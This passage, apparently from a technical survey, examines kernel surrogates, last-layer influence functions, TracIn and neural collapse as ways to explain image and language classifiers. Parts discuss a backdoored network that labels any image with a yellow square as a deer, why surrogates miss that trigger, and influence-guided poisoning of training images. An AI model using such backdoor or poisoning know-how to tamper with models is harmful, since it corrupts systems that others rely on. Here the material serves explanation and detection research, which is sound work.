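On BERT-base, however, the last-layer surrogate shares more of the network's errors than the trace NTK surrogate does. The networks misclassify about 17% of the 1,049 test sentences, or roughly 174. If each surrogate makes as many errors as its network, the last-layer surrogate's rate of 0.91 means that it disagrees with the network on about 16 sentences, compared with about 69 for the trace NTK surrogate. So the last-layer surrogate nearly always makes the same decision as the network. The trace NTK surrogate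 makes a different decision about four times as often, but it ranks sentences by the network's confidence well, which the last-layer surrogate does poorly. Someone who wants to explain why BERT rejected a particular sentence might reasonably prefer the surrogate that also rejects it.

The last-layer kernel's $\tau$ is also less certain for BERT-base than for ResNet-18. In the draft, the BERT-base $\tau$ was only 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.09 over the four networks. The ResNet-18 $\tau$ barely changed between the versions, from 0.632 to 0.630, but it comes from a single network.

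The draft also tests the several-layer kernel from the yellow-square experiment, which doesn't use gradients. It reached 0.763 on the ResNet-18 and 0.74 on BERT-base, close to the trace NTK. Much of the gap between the last-layer kernel and the trace NTK may therefore not depend on gradients.

Summary numbers don't show which images the last-layer surrogate and the network classify alike. One CIFAR-10 photograph shows a person sitting on the nose of a plane, and the network classifies it as a horse. The surrogates from the last-layer kernel, the trace NTK and the several-layer kernel all make the same mistake. Another photograph shows a dog with blurry text above it. The network and the other surrogates compared classify it correctly, but the last-layer surrogate doesn't.

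### Why the last-layer surrogate isn't an exact copy

It seems odd that the last-layer kernel scored lower than the trace NTK, because the network is exactly linear in its last-layer features. If the training features span the whole feature space, some set of example weights reproduces $W$, and the surrogate then matches the network on every input, with $\tau = 1$. For a ResNet-18, one could find such weights by solving a least-squares problem with 512 unknowns per class. The trace NTK has no such guarantee, because its gradient vectors have far more entries than there are training images.

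The studies differ in the version of the kernel they use and in what they fit it to:

| Study | Kernel | Fitted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Inner product | Network's outputs | Pearson correlation almost 1 |
| Qadeer and colleagues | Inner product | Labels | Smaller test errors than the network |
| Engel and colleagues, main results | Cosine | Labels | $\tau$ of 0.630 and 0.52 |
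| Engel and colleagues, appendix | Cosine | Network's outputs | $\tau$ of 0.629 and 0.38 |

Engel and colleagues compared the trace NTK with and without normalisation, but they did not include an unnormalised last-layer kernel. With that kernel, a surrogate that exactly copies the network is guaranteed to exist.

Normalising the feature vectors can by itself lower $\tau$ without changing any predicted class. For example, a two-class network without bias terms might favour the correct class by 4 logits on one image and by 6 on another. If their feature vectors have lengths 2 and 4, dividing by these lengths changes the margins to 2 and 1.5. The predicted classes stay the same, but the network is more confident about the second image, while the normalised model is more confident about the first. Rescaling all the normalised model's weights by a common factor can't restore the original order.

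It is unknown how much of the shortfall comes from this. In the draft, normalising the trace NTK raised $\tau$ from 0.662 to 0.776 on the ResNet-18 and from about 0.6 to 0.78 on BERT-base. Normalisation keeps a few training examples with very large gradients from dominating the kernel, and the last-layer kernel might benefit in the same way when the fit is imperfect. But a surrogate using the normalised last-layer kernel can't copy the network exactly unless all feature vectors have the same length.

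Refitting to the labels is a separate reason that a surrogate's predictions differ from the network's. *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* recommends refitting as a way to improve a network, but any such improvement makes the surrogate a less faithful copy of the network.

If the network already fits its training data, refitting the last layer has less to improve, but it can still move the weights away from the network's own $W$. Once a linear layer classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights always lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum. The surrogate then depends on when the solver stops, which need not be at $W$.

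Engel and colleagues found that fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the labels did not make it follow the network more closely. With the last-layer kernel, $\tau$ was 0.629 on the ResNet-18, practically the same as with labels, and 0.38 on BERT-base, which is lower than with labels. They suspect that labels work better because the surrogate and the network then solve the same optimisation problem.

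A simpler reason to expect no gain is that the BERT networks classify more than 99% of their training sentences correctly, so fitting to their predicted classes is almost the same as fitting to the labels. Probabilities contain more information than classes in principle, but when nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, very different logits produce almost the same targets. Fitting to the logits would avoid this problem.

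In the same appendix, with the network's outputs as targets, the trace NTK fell from 0.776 to 0.442 on the ResNet-18, well below the last-layer kernel. The projected pseudo-NTK scored highest, at 0.671. On BERT-base the trace NTK still led, 0.50 to 0.38. If the targets were nearly the same as before, they can't explain such a large drop, so something else about the fitting probably changed too. The trace NTK's earlier advantage on the ResNet-18 therefore depends on the fitting procedure as well as the kernel.

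The solver may also handicap the last-layer kernel. Let $K$ be the Gram matrix, $\alpha$ the vector of example weights, and $r$ the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the surrogate's outputs. The outputs are $K\alpha$, so a gradient step on the example weights changes $\alpha$ by $-\eta K r$ and the outputs by $-\eta K^2 r$. A gradient step on the last layer changes the outputs by $-\eta K r$. Suppose the training features vary strongly in one direction and weakly in another, and the matching eigenvalues of $K$ differ by a factor of 100. Gradient descent on the last layer then fits the weak direction 100 times more slowly than the strong one, while gradient descent on the example weights fits it 10,000 times more slowly. A surrogate whose training stops early may therefore miss distinctions that the network's own last layer uses.

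For BERT-base, the last-layer kernel may not have used the features that the last layer receives. Engel and colleagues list the layers behind their several-layer kernel, and the last entry before the classifier is the linear step of the pooling layer. The standard model applies a tanh after that step, so if the last-layer kernel also used the linear step's output, the network's output isn't exactly linear in the kernel's features.

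This suggests that 0.630 and 0.52 mostly reflect how one surrogate was set up. An inner-product surrogate fitted to the logits would score 1 by construction. Yolcu and colleagues later found that representer points closely match the network, which is consistent with this because representer points use the inner product. But a perfect score wouldn't validate the explanation, because the null space still allows many different rankings of the training examples with the same outputs.

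### The yellow square

The hardest result to explain comes from the network that learned to call any image with a yellow square a deer. The draft's figures, with accuracy differences in percentage points, are:

| Kernel | $\tau$, clean | $\tau$, marked | Accuracy difference, clean | Accuracy difference, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Several-layer | 0.430 | 0.261 | −2.73 | −13.98 |
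| Last-layer | 0.552 | 0.454 | −3.50 | −81.25 |

"Accuracy" on marked images must mean agreement with the planted label. The network calls nearly all of them deer, so its accuracy on their real classes would be too low for a surrogate to fall 81 points below it. The last-layer surrogate therefore calls fewer than a fifth of the marked images deer. Its $\tau$ on those images is still 0.454, higher than that of the several-layer kernel, which matches most of the network's decisions, so choosing by $\tau$ alone would select the wrong surrogate.

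The last-layer kernel's detection figures are impossible, most likely because precision and recall were swapped in its row. With equal numbers of clean and marked test images, a recall of 1.65% and a precision of 50.61% would mean the kernel flagged about 1.65% of the marked images and 1.61% of the clean ones. Chance alone would give a similar rate. A tenth of the training images have the square, so if the similarities didn't depend on it, at least three of the five nearest training images would have it about 0.9% of the time.

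Both failures suggest that the square hardly affected the similarities. It must have affected the last-layer features, though, because the network computes its prediction from them. Those features can't have become indistinguishable from the features of ordinary deer, because a surrogate would then classify the marked images as deer too.

The paper doesn't explain the result or name the layer it used in this network. One possibility is that the square occupied a weak direction in the features to which the last layer gave a large weight. Imagine three features, for car-like shapes, horse-like shapes and the square:

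| Image | Features |
|---|---|
| Marked car | (10, 0, 1) |
| Clean car | (10, 0, 0) |
| Marked horse | (0, 10, 1) |

The marked car has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the clean car and 0.01 with the marked horse, so a search for similar images returns clean cars. But if the car logit is 5 times the first feature and the deer logit is 100 times the third, the marked car scores 50 for car and 100 for deer, and the network classifies it as a deer. A surrogate fitted with a solver that learns weak directions slowly would also miss the square and classify the image as a car.

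The kernel may also have used features from the wrong layer, or the code may have contained an error. A quick check is to multiply the stored features by the network's own $W$, add $b$ and compare the result with the network's logits. If they match, the features are the right ones and the fault lies in the similarity measure and the fit. Until someone does this, the 81-point loss is a good reason to test a surrogate on unusual inputs, but it is weak evidence that last-layer features lack the necessary information.

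### Adversarial images and other limits

Engel and colleagues also tested surrogates on adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes designed to make a model fail. They trained small networks to tell handwritten sevens from ones and built support vector machines on the networks' NTKs. The support vector machines failed at much smaller pixel changes than the networks did. This happened both when the attack targeted each model directly and when it used images made for another model.

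This test didn't include the last-layer kernel, and the result may not apply to it. An exact copy of the last layer would fail on the same adversarial images as the network, because both compute their outputs from the same features. A surrogate with normalised features and refitted weights would not necessarily fail on the same images.

The published evidence on the last-layer kernel's $\tau$ covers one ResNet-18, four copies of BERT-base and the yellow-square network, all small by 2026 standards. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that using only one ResNet-18 is a limitation. They also cite earlier work in which kernel surrogates and their networks improved at different rates as training data increased, so agreement at one training-set size may not hold at another. They accept that similar outputs don't prove that the surrogate and the network produce them in the same way.

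## Influence estimates computed on the last layer alone

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a network would have turned out if a particular training example had been left out. Even a surrogate that copies the network exactly doesn't provide this information. Statisticians developed influence functions for linear models in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to neural networks. They require a lot of computation for a whole network, so researchers have often restricted them to the last layer. The last-layer version uses nearly the same quantities as the representer value, but it can rank the examples differently.

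### From removing an example to a formula

Let $J$ be the average training loss plus the L2 penalty, $\theta$ the trained parameters at its minimum, and $H$ the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at that point. If we give training example $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves by some amount $\Delta$, and the derivative is zero at the new minimum:

$$\nabla J(\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L_i(\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

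Since $\nabla J(\theta) = 0$, the first term is about $H\Delta$. The second is about $\epsilon \nabla L_i(\theta)$, so

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L_i$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing example $i$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. This raises the loss on a test example by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L_t^\top H^{-1} \nabla L_i$$

A positive value means the training example was helpful. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign and no $1/n$ because it describes the effect of adding weight to a training example.

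The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that $H$ is invertible. Whole networks usually violate both assumptions. Freezing the features leaves only the matrix $W$ to train, and cross-entropy loss with an L2 penalty is convex in $W$ and has a single minimum. Without the penalty, $H$ can't be inverted, because adding the same vector to every row of $W$ doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

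### Error times similarity times error

Write $e_i$ for the prediction error on example $i$, the label minus the predicted probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer is $-e_i f_i^\top$, the error times the features. With two classes, one output is enough and the error is a single number, so the estimated rise in test loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\; e_i \,\big(f_i^\top H^{-1} f_t\big)\, e_t, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j)\, f_j f_j^\top + 2\lambda I$$

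The middle factor is the last-layer kernel with $H^{-1}$ inserted, which gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little, because changing the weights in those directions raises the loss on few other examples. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four among about 20,000 patients, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

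The inverse Hessian can also change the sign of the similarity. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, which is the same mathematical problem as training a last layer on frozen features. Pixel values are never negative, so without $H^{-1}$ every training 7 counted as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. With $H^{-1}$, many training 7s counted as harmful. Label-fitted representer values on ReLU features can't mark some 7s as helpful and others as harmful, because the label fixes their sign.

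### TracIn on the last layer

TracIn measures influence over the training run instead of at the final minimum. In its ideal form, a training example's influence on a test example is the total fall in the test example's loss over all the steps that used the training example. These influences add up to the whole fall in that loss during training. Computing them requires knowing the test example during training and using one training example per step, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic.

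The practical version in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* makes two approximations. It replaces the change in loss at a step with the step size times the inner product of the training and test gradients. On a small network for handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978. It also computes gradients only at saved checkpoints, assuming that training visits each example once between checkpoints:

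$$\text{TracIn}(i,t) = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla L_i(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla L_t(\theta_k)$$

On the last layer, each term becomes

$$\eta_k\,(e_i \cdot e_t)\,(f_i \cdot f_t)$$

with the errors and features taken from checkpoint $k$. This holds for any number of classes. It also saves a lot of work. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, the last layer's gradient has about two million entries, but the two inner products need only about 3,000 multiplications.

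The choice of checkpoints affects the result. On the digit network, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the scores at checkpoint 30 found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while those at checkpoint 150 found more of the mislabelled trucks.

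### Which scores need the test label

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, write all three methods as a training factor times a similarity times a test factor. For a two-class last layer, leaving out constants, the factors are:

| Score | Training factor | Similarity | Test factor | Needs test label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer value | Example weight | $f_i \cdot f_t$ | 1 | No |
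| Influence on the logit | $e_i$ | $f_i^\top H^{-1} f_t$ | 1 | No |
| Influence on the loss | $e_i$ | $f_i^\top H^{-1} f_t$ | $e_t$ | Yes |
| TracIn on the loss | $e_i$ at each checkpoint | $f_i \cdot f_t$ at each checkpoint | $e_t$ at each checkpoint | Yes |

TracIn can explain a logit instead of the loss, in which case its test factor is also 1. If the true label is unknown, we can use the predicted class, but the score then explains the network's confidence in its answer, not its error.

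The test factor can reverse the sign of every score. In the three-point example, where the output for the test point (2, 1) is 1.25, C makes the largest positive contribution. If the test label is 2, the output is too low, so C helps. If the label is 1, the output is too high, and C counts as harmful because it raises the output.

### Contribution and removal in the three-point example

For the three-point example, the Hessian, scaled to match the summed loss, is

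$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $H^{-1}$ inserted, the similarities to (2, 1) are 0.625, 0.125 and 0.75, the same values as in the exact removal effects. Multiplying them by the errors 0.25, −0.75 and 0.5 gives the first-order influence on the output.

| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the output | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Fall in output if removed, first-order estimate | 0.156 | −0.094 | 0.375 |
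| Fall in output if removed, exact refit | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.75 |

Ranked by size, A is above B in the influence estimates and under exact removal, but below B in the contributions. A unit push on B's prediction changes $\theta$ by $H^{-1} f_B = (-0.125, 0.375)$. The second parameter rises, but this also raises the prediction for C, so the first parameter falls to compensate. The effects of these two changes on the test prediction mostly cancel, giving $-0.25 + 0.375 = 0.125$. The plain inner product of B and the test point, which is 1, does not include this compensation.

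Contributions and removal effects can even have opposite signs. For a test point with features (1, 4), A contributes +0.25 to an output of −0.25, but refitting without A raises the output to −0.2 instead of lowering it.

The first-order estimates are too small because an example's own error grows once the model no longer trains on it. With squared loss, the exact effect is the estimate divided by $1 - h_i$, where

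$$h_i = f_i^\top H^{-1} f_i$$

Statisticians call $h_i$ the leverage of example $i$. It is 0.375 for A and B and 0.5 for C. These values are very high because there are only three examples. The leverages can't add up to more than the number of features, so with 512 features and 50,000 images the average is at most about 0.01. For most images in such a fit, the first-order estimate would therefore be very close to the exact effect.

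*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) also uses $H^{-1}$ to split the output, but it multiplies the reshaped similarity by each label instead of each error. For the test point (2, 1), this gives 0.625, −0.125 and 0.75, which again add up to 1.25. These terms rank the examples in the same order as removal does, but they aren't removal effects either.

### What freezing the features leaves out

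A last-layer influence function estimates the effect of removing an example and refitting $W$ with the features held fixed. But removing the example before training would also have changed the features, perhaps including those of the test input. Leaving out the lower layers can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, as it did for $(1,-5)$ and $(2,1)$ in the network with two ReLU units.

Last-layer TracIn uses the features from each checkpoint, but its scores count only the effect of changing $W$. They therefore no longer add up, even approximately, to the full fall in test loss.

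Freezing the earlier layers is the right choice when training changed only the last layer. Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of Inception v3, a large image network, to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. Some of the most helpful training images for a test image of a fish were of dogs. They then used the influence formula to make imperceptible changes to training images, retraining the last layer after each change. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, changing one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction. The estimates had therefore found changes with real effects, at least on the last layer.

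The photographs came from ImageNet, and the network was probably pretrained on ImageNet too. Some of the 1,800 images may therefore have helped shape the frozen features. Removing such an image from the last layer's training set would not remove its whole effect on the model.

### How common the restriction is

Researchers commonly computed influence estimates on the last layer alone from the start. In 2018, Yeh and colleagues followed Koh and Liang in computing influence functions on only the last layer for their comparison on Animals with Attributes. The TracIn paper did the same on CIFAR-10 because the Hessian of the whole ResNet-56 required too much computation. It also restricted TracIn to the last layer on CIFAR-10, on 560,000 encyclopedia entries and on ImageNet.

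In 2022, Yeh and colleagues described computing influence on the last layer alone as usual practice for large networks, though papers often did not state it explicitly. This makes older comparisons hard to interpret, because a result reported for "influence functions" may apply only to the last layer, and a poor result there is weak evidence against the full method.

Influence estimates are restricted to the last layer because the whole network's Hessian is so large. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the last layer's Hessian has about 26 million entries and takes up roughly 100 megabytes, while the whole network's would take up nearly 500 terabytes. The full Hessian of BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, would take up about 48 petabytes. Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, but this still takes many passes through the network for each test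 input.

Full-network estimates are possible for small models. Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. They made the Hessian invertible by adding a multiple of the identity matrix, called a damping term. The estimated and actual changes in loss after removing single examples had a correlation of 0.86. The TracIn paper used a randomised approximation for a digit-recognition network with 240,000 parameters, but the calculation sometimes failed to converge and the scores were noisy.

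### When the loss is almost zero

Influence on the loss includes the test error $e_t$ as a factor, so it is close to zero when the network is confident and correct. In 2018, Yeh and colleagues computed influence functions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found that for more than 300 of them, every training image had an influence of exactly zero. For roughly 200 more, the largest influence was between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-28}$. They saw the same failure in a toy problem with two well-separated groups of points, where the representer values still picked out points near the boundary.

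They attribute this to the flatness of the loss. The exact zeros are presumably due to rounding. A softmax never gives an error of exactly zero, but standard 32-bit numbers can't represent positive values below about $10^{-45}$.

This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't mean that no training example mattered. For a two-class last layer, $e_t$ multiplies every training example's score by the same number, so in exact arithmetic a tiny $e_t$ leaves the ranking by size unchanged. Explaining the logit instead of the loss removes this factor. With more than two classes, $e_t$ also determines how much each class counts, so we have to choose which logit, or which difference between two logits, to explain.

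Changing the target doesn't help when the training errors $e_i$ are tiny as well, a problem that TracIn partly avoids by using earlier checkpoints.

### Outliers and normalised scores

Large training errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose one training image has an error of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.2 to the test image, while another has an error of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.95. The products are 0.18 and 0.0095, so the poorly fitted image ranks far ahead despite having little in common with the test image. It would probably rank highly for many other test images too.

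*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) observed that the examples with the highest influence are often outliers or mislabelled, which makes them poor explanations. To avoid this, the TracIn paper left out misclassified training examples before showing its lists for text and ImageNet. The leading opponents of an encyclopedia entry on the Spanish president Manuel Azaña were then artists with political connections, including a pop singer who was also a politician. Filtering didn't remove every odd result, since the opponents of a chameleon image included broccoli and jackfruit as well as a similar lizard.

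Barshan and colleagues instead limit an example's overall effect on the model and look for the example with the largest effect on one prediction within that limit. We can do this by dividing the influence by the length of the parameter change, $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L_i \rVert$. On a two-class last layer, the size of $e_i$ then cancels, leaving only its sign. Barshan and colleagues found the resulting examples more intuitive than those from ordinary influence functions. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) presents relative influence as a way to penalise examples that would otherwise appear in explanations of many different inputs.

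GradCos, the cosine between two loss gradients, does something similar without a Hessian. On the last layer it splits into two cosines:

$$\cos(\nabla L_i, \nabla L_t) = \cos(e_i, e_t)\,\cos(f_i, f_t)$$

The first factor, the error cosine, compares the network's errors on the two inputs. The second is the normalised last-layer kernel. For two dog photographs, the error cosine is 1 if the network gives all the probability it doesn't assign to "dog" to "horse" in both cases. It is 0.5 if that probability goes to "horse" for one photograph and "cat" for the other. With two classes, the error cosine is 1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones, so GradCos on the last layer is the normalised kernel with its sign flipped when the labels differ.

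Bacha and George chose GradCos for a ResNet-18 partly because it needs no matrix inversion. They also cite tests by Hanawa and colleagues in which GradCos met three minimal requirements for a similarity score better than the other methods compared. One requirement is that the most similar training example should belong to the same class. With a two-class last layer and ReLU features, GradCos meets this requirement almost automatically, as does DualDA.

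Normalised scores, however, no longer estimate the effect of removing an example. A training image with an error of 0.000001 can rank above one with an error of 0.5, even though removing the first would barely change the last layer. This is a problem for someone looking for wrong labels, who wants examples with large errors to stand out, but usually not for someone looking for recognisable precedents.

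### Methods for large models in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for large language models generally use more than the last layer. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews several alternatives, including EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer separately, and DataInf, which is designed for fine-tuning methods that train a small set of added parameters.

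EK-FAC and the simpler K-FAC use the same structure that makes last-layer scores easy to compute. In any linear layer, the gradient is a backpropagated error $\delta$ times the layer's inputs $a$. K-FAC replaces the layer's large curvature matrix with two small ones, $Y$ for the errors and $A$ for the inputs. If each example passes through the layer once, the layer's influence score becomes

$$\big(\delta_i^\top Y^{-1} \delta_t\big)\,\big(a_i^\top A^{-1} a_t\big)$$

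The total is a sum of such terms over the layers. The last-layer score is the term in which $a$ is the feature vector $f$, so these methods extend the last-layer calculation.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens: K-FAC over the model's linear layers; TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients; and a gradient comparison without curvature correction. With compressed gradients, a method can use many layers without storing every gradient value. The paper also scaled all scores to unit length so that a few very large gradients wouldn't dominate. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) had described the same problem with outliers.

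To test whether the scores found the right data, Sindlinger and colleagues chose grammatical patterns and facts, then trained one model with the relevant sentences and one without. The most influential examples were, on average, relevant to the model's output but didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

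Using more layers therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and it brings back difficulties that freezing the earlier layers avoids. Large models rarely finish training at a minimum, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the usual fixes for the Hessian shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. Retraining with a different random seed can also change that effect. With frozen features and an L2 penalty, the last layer has a single minimum, so the effect of removing an example is well defined. However, this is the effect on a model that keeps the features the removed example helped to create.

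## Why examples of one class become hard to tell apart

A last-layer kernel can rank training examples only by differences that remain in the final features. When a classifier trains for long enough, most differences between examples of the same class disappear from those features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It is largely unrelated to "model collapse", which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as the failure of generative models that train on their own output.

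### What converges, and when

Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers after they had learned to classify every training example correctly. During this period, which they call the terminal phase, the training error stays at zero, but the loss keeps falling and the features keep changing.

The features of each class's training examples move towards the average for that class. The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, or −1/9 for CIFAR-10. Each row of $W$ comes to point in the same direction as its class's average, and the network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to an example's features.

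These cosines are computed after subtracting the overall average, but the last-layer kernel is computed without that subtraction. ReLU features have no negative entries, so their inner products can't be negative. Ten class averages at right angles to each other would fit both this constraint and the cosines, because subtracting their common average leaves cosines of exactly −1/9. The last-layer kernel between classes would then be zero.

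To measure the collapse within classes, Papyan and colleagues compute

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\, \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero. For example, with two classes and a single feature, class averages of 0 and 10, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the measure is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{25} = 0.02$. Halving the standard deviation reduces it to 0.005.

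Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets. They defined the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet), because wrong labels in some datasets can prevent a perfect score. The measure fell during training and kept falling well into the terminal phase.

### A ranking that doesn't depend on the test input

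Suppose the collapse is complete, so that every training example of class $c$ has the same features $\mu_c$. The representer value of example $i$ from that class for the logit of class $k$ is then

$$\alpha_{k,i}\,(\mu_c \cdot f_t)$$

Examples of the class differ only in their weight $\alpha_{k,i}$. Changing the test input multiplies all of their values by the same factor, so their order by size stays the same. This holds even if the test input's features haven't collapsed. With ReLU features and label-fitted weights, only examples labelled "dog" can raise the dog logit, so the same training dogs head the list for every test image.

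At the limit, where all examples of a class have identical features, even this fixed order disappears. Examples with the same features get the same probabilities, and if they also have the same label, the penalised fit gives them the same weight, so all 5,000 training dogs in CIFAR-10 tie. Fitting a copy of the network's outputs or inserting an inverse Hessian doesn't break the tie, because both methods still use the identical features. Adding up weights over training can break it, but the resulting order is again the same for every test input.

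A nearly fixed ranking can appear long before the limit, because softmax errors depend exponentially on the logits. If the correct logit in a two-class network exceeds the other by 6 for one training dog and by 10 for another, their errors are about 0.0025 and 0.000045. The first dog has about 54 times the weight, so it ranks higher for any test image unless the second dog is more than 54 times as similar to that image as the first is.

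Leaving out the weights and ranking by similarity alone only partly solves the problem. Write the features of a training example as $\mu_c + \delta_i$ and those of a test input from the same class as $\mu_c + \delta_t$. Their inner product is

$$\mu_c\cdot\mu_c + \mu_c\cdot\delta_t + \delta_i\cdot\mu_c + \delta_i\cdot\delta_t$$

Only the last two terms differ between training examples, and only the last one compares a training example with the test input. That term is a product of two small deviations, so it shrinks faster than $\delta_i\cdot\mu_c$ as both deviations collapse. The plain inner product therefore ends up largest for the training examples whose features extend furthest in the direction of the class average.

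For example, suppose the class average is (10, 0) and there are three training images, P, Q and R. One test image has the same features as Q, and another has the same features as R.

| Training image | Features | Inner product with (10, 1) | Inner product with (10, −1) | Cosine with (10, 1) | Cosine with (10, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (11, 0) | 110 | 110 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Q | (10, 1) | 101 | 99 | 1 | 0.980 |
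| R | (10, −1) | 99 | 101 | 0.980 | 1 |

The inner product ranks P first for both test images, while cosine similarity ranks the exact match first each time. Normalising therefore helps retrieval in a partly collapsed network, even though it can make a surrogate less faithful. If the collapse were complete, normalising would not help, because P, Q and R would have the same features.

### How far real networks are from the limit

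Real networks stop short of full collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree, since its signs appear before the terminal phase and strengthen gradually during it. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that the collapse seen on training images does not appear on test images, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as its example. The lack of collapse on test images helps plain retrieval, because $\delta_t$ stays large enough for the comparison with the test input to affect the result, but it does not help the weighted ranking if the training features have collapsed.

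The standard measure also ignores variation outside the directions in which the class averages differ, because the matrix $\Sigma_B$ covers only those directions. With ten classes there are at most nine of them, so for a ResNet-18 with 512 features, the measure ignores at least 503 directions. The features of two dog photographs could still differ in those directions when the measure is close to zero. Papyan and colleagues define collapse as the loss of all variation within a class, but their published curves don't test this directly.

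### The same three photographs for every test image

In 2021, Sui and colleagues found such a fixed ranking in practice. They computed representer points for four CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet had assigned to the same class. All four had the same top three training images, in the same order. With a recurrent network trained on film reviews, two positive test reviews also shared their top three training reviews, although one discussed historical accuracy and the other discussed a film about theological grace.

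Four images and two reviews are very little evidence, but Sui and colleagues also plotted the ranking for a two-class task, horses against cars, and found that it correlated strongly with a quantity computed from the training example alone. Their explanation is that each training example's loss gradient dominates the product and outweighs the small differences between test inputs. They don't mention or measure neural collapse. The two explanations are compatible, because collapse shrinks the differences in similarity while the softmax keeps the differences in weight large.

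The other examples from the horse and car task show how the fixed order works. Two training images appeared in the lists for all three selected test images. One supported the prediction for two of the test images and opposed it for the third, and the other did the reverse. In a two-class model, an example's weight for one class is the negative of its weight for the other, so the strongest supporters of one class are also the strongest opponents of the other.

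Yeh and colleagues' network mistook 12 antelopes for deer, and the same four training images were among the strongest opponents of "antelope" for all 12. If the ranking hardly depends on the test input, these images would probably also come up for correctly classified antelopes. In that case, their repeated appearance is weak evidence that they caused the 12 errors, though they may still be badly labelled.

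Sui and colleagues also object that representer points explain a refitted network, whose top examples change with the penalty. Madsen and colleagues say the refit has minimal impact on the predictions. Both can be true, because differences between the original and refitted networks' outputs can be too small to matter for the predictions and still determine the ranking of examples.

### The local Jacobian expansion

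To avoid the refit, Sui and colleagues derive the sum from the original last layer. For a two-class network with one output, write $w^\dagger$ for the trained weights of that layer. The method has four steps:

1. Assume that training ended near a stationary point, so that the average gradient of the loss at $w^\dagger$ is about zero.
2. Take one small gradient step in the direction that raises the loss. This gives nearby weights $w^*$, where the average gradient $g$ isn't zero.
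3. Approximate the gradient at $w^\dagger$ from $w^*$, using the Hessian $H$ at $w^*$. Since the result must be about zero, $0 \approx g + H(w^\dagger - w^*)$.
4. Solve for the trained weights, which gives $w^\dagger \approx w^* - H^{-1}g$, and multiply by the test features.

The gradient $g$ is an average over training examples. If $e_i$ is the error on example $i$ at $w^*$, the output becomes

$$z(x_t) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\Big(w^*\cdot f_t + e_i\, f_i^\top H^{-1} f_t\Big)$$

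and each term of the sum is one example's contribution. The paper writes these contributions as an example weight times the plain inner product, by moving $H^{-1}$ into the weight. That doesn't work in general, because $H^{-1}$ is a matrix that mixes the features and has to stand between the two feature vectors.

The first part of each contribution is the same for every training example. Added together, these shared parts make up almost the whole output, because $w^*$ is only a small step from $w^\dagger$. If the output is 10 and $w^*$ gives 9.9, the method divides 9.9 equally among all training examples, however little they resemble the test input. The individual parts add up to only the remaining 0.1.

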